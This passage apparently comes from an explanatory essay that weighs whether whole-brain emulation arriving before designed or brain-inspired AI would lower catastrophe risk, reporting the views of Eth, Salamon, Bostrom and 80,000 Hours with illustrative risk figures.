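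Much of this depends on how fast emulations think. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that they might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. Salamon repeats a joke she attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls by one IQ point every 18 months. To emulations running at 1,000 times normal speed, those 18 months would feel like 1,500 years, which is plenty of time to prepare. At five times normal speed, which is closer to what today's chips might manage, they would feel like seven and a half years. The extra time would still be useful, but it would be a much weaker reason to accept the risk of emulation.

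Emulations might speed up the dangerous research as well as the safety research. If several companies owned emulations, each could set its own to work on more powerful AI, and $b$ could be higher than the risk of building that AI directly.

Bostrom also considers the opposite order, in which AI designed from scratch comes before emulations. According to Eth, Bostrom reasons that designed AI will eventually be the most powerful kind, so people will have to face the transition to it whatever happens first. If that transition goes well, the resulting AI could presumably help manage any later emulations, leaving only one major danger to survive. Eth agrees that the transition to designed AI is the larger danger, which is why he wants emulations to help with it.

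The calculation leaves out the possibility that an emulation project produces brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if brain-inspired AI comes first. With $b$ at 10%, the risk would fall from 20% to 14.5% if emulation came first, a gain of 5.5 points, but would rise by 20 points if brain-inspired AI came first. The project would then do more good than harm only if it added at least 3.6 times as much to the chance of emulation coming first as to the chance of brain-inspired AI coming first. Salamon acknowledges this problem, which arises because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all help develop both technologies.

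Eth hopes to avoid the problem by choosing which technology to support. He thinks brain-inspired AI mainly requires understanding the brain's principles, while emulation requires much more detail about the brain's parts. He therefore favours nanoscale probes that could record inside a living brain at a finer scale than a single cell. He doubts emulation is possible without them, so he thinks they would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. But he also lists them among the technologies that would advance neuroscience in general, so they might help the developers of brain-inspired AI just as much.

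On balance, Eth favours emulation arriving before AI designed from scratch, provided that speeding up emulation doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. Salamon thinks a world with emulations is "probably better" placed to reach a good outcome, but she is least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once he includes the second.

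80,000 Hours isn't sure that speeding up emulation would be good, though it thinks research on how to govern the technology could be important. Emulation has the advantage that it should be easier to see coming, because researchers will probably emulate a worm long before a person. The organisation thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. Even advocates' forecasts put human emulation in the late 2040s, so a person could accept the first condition and still doubt the second.
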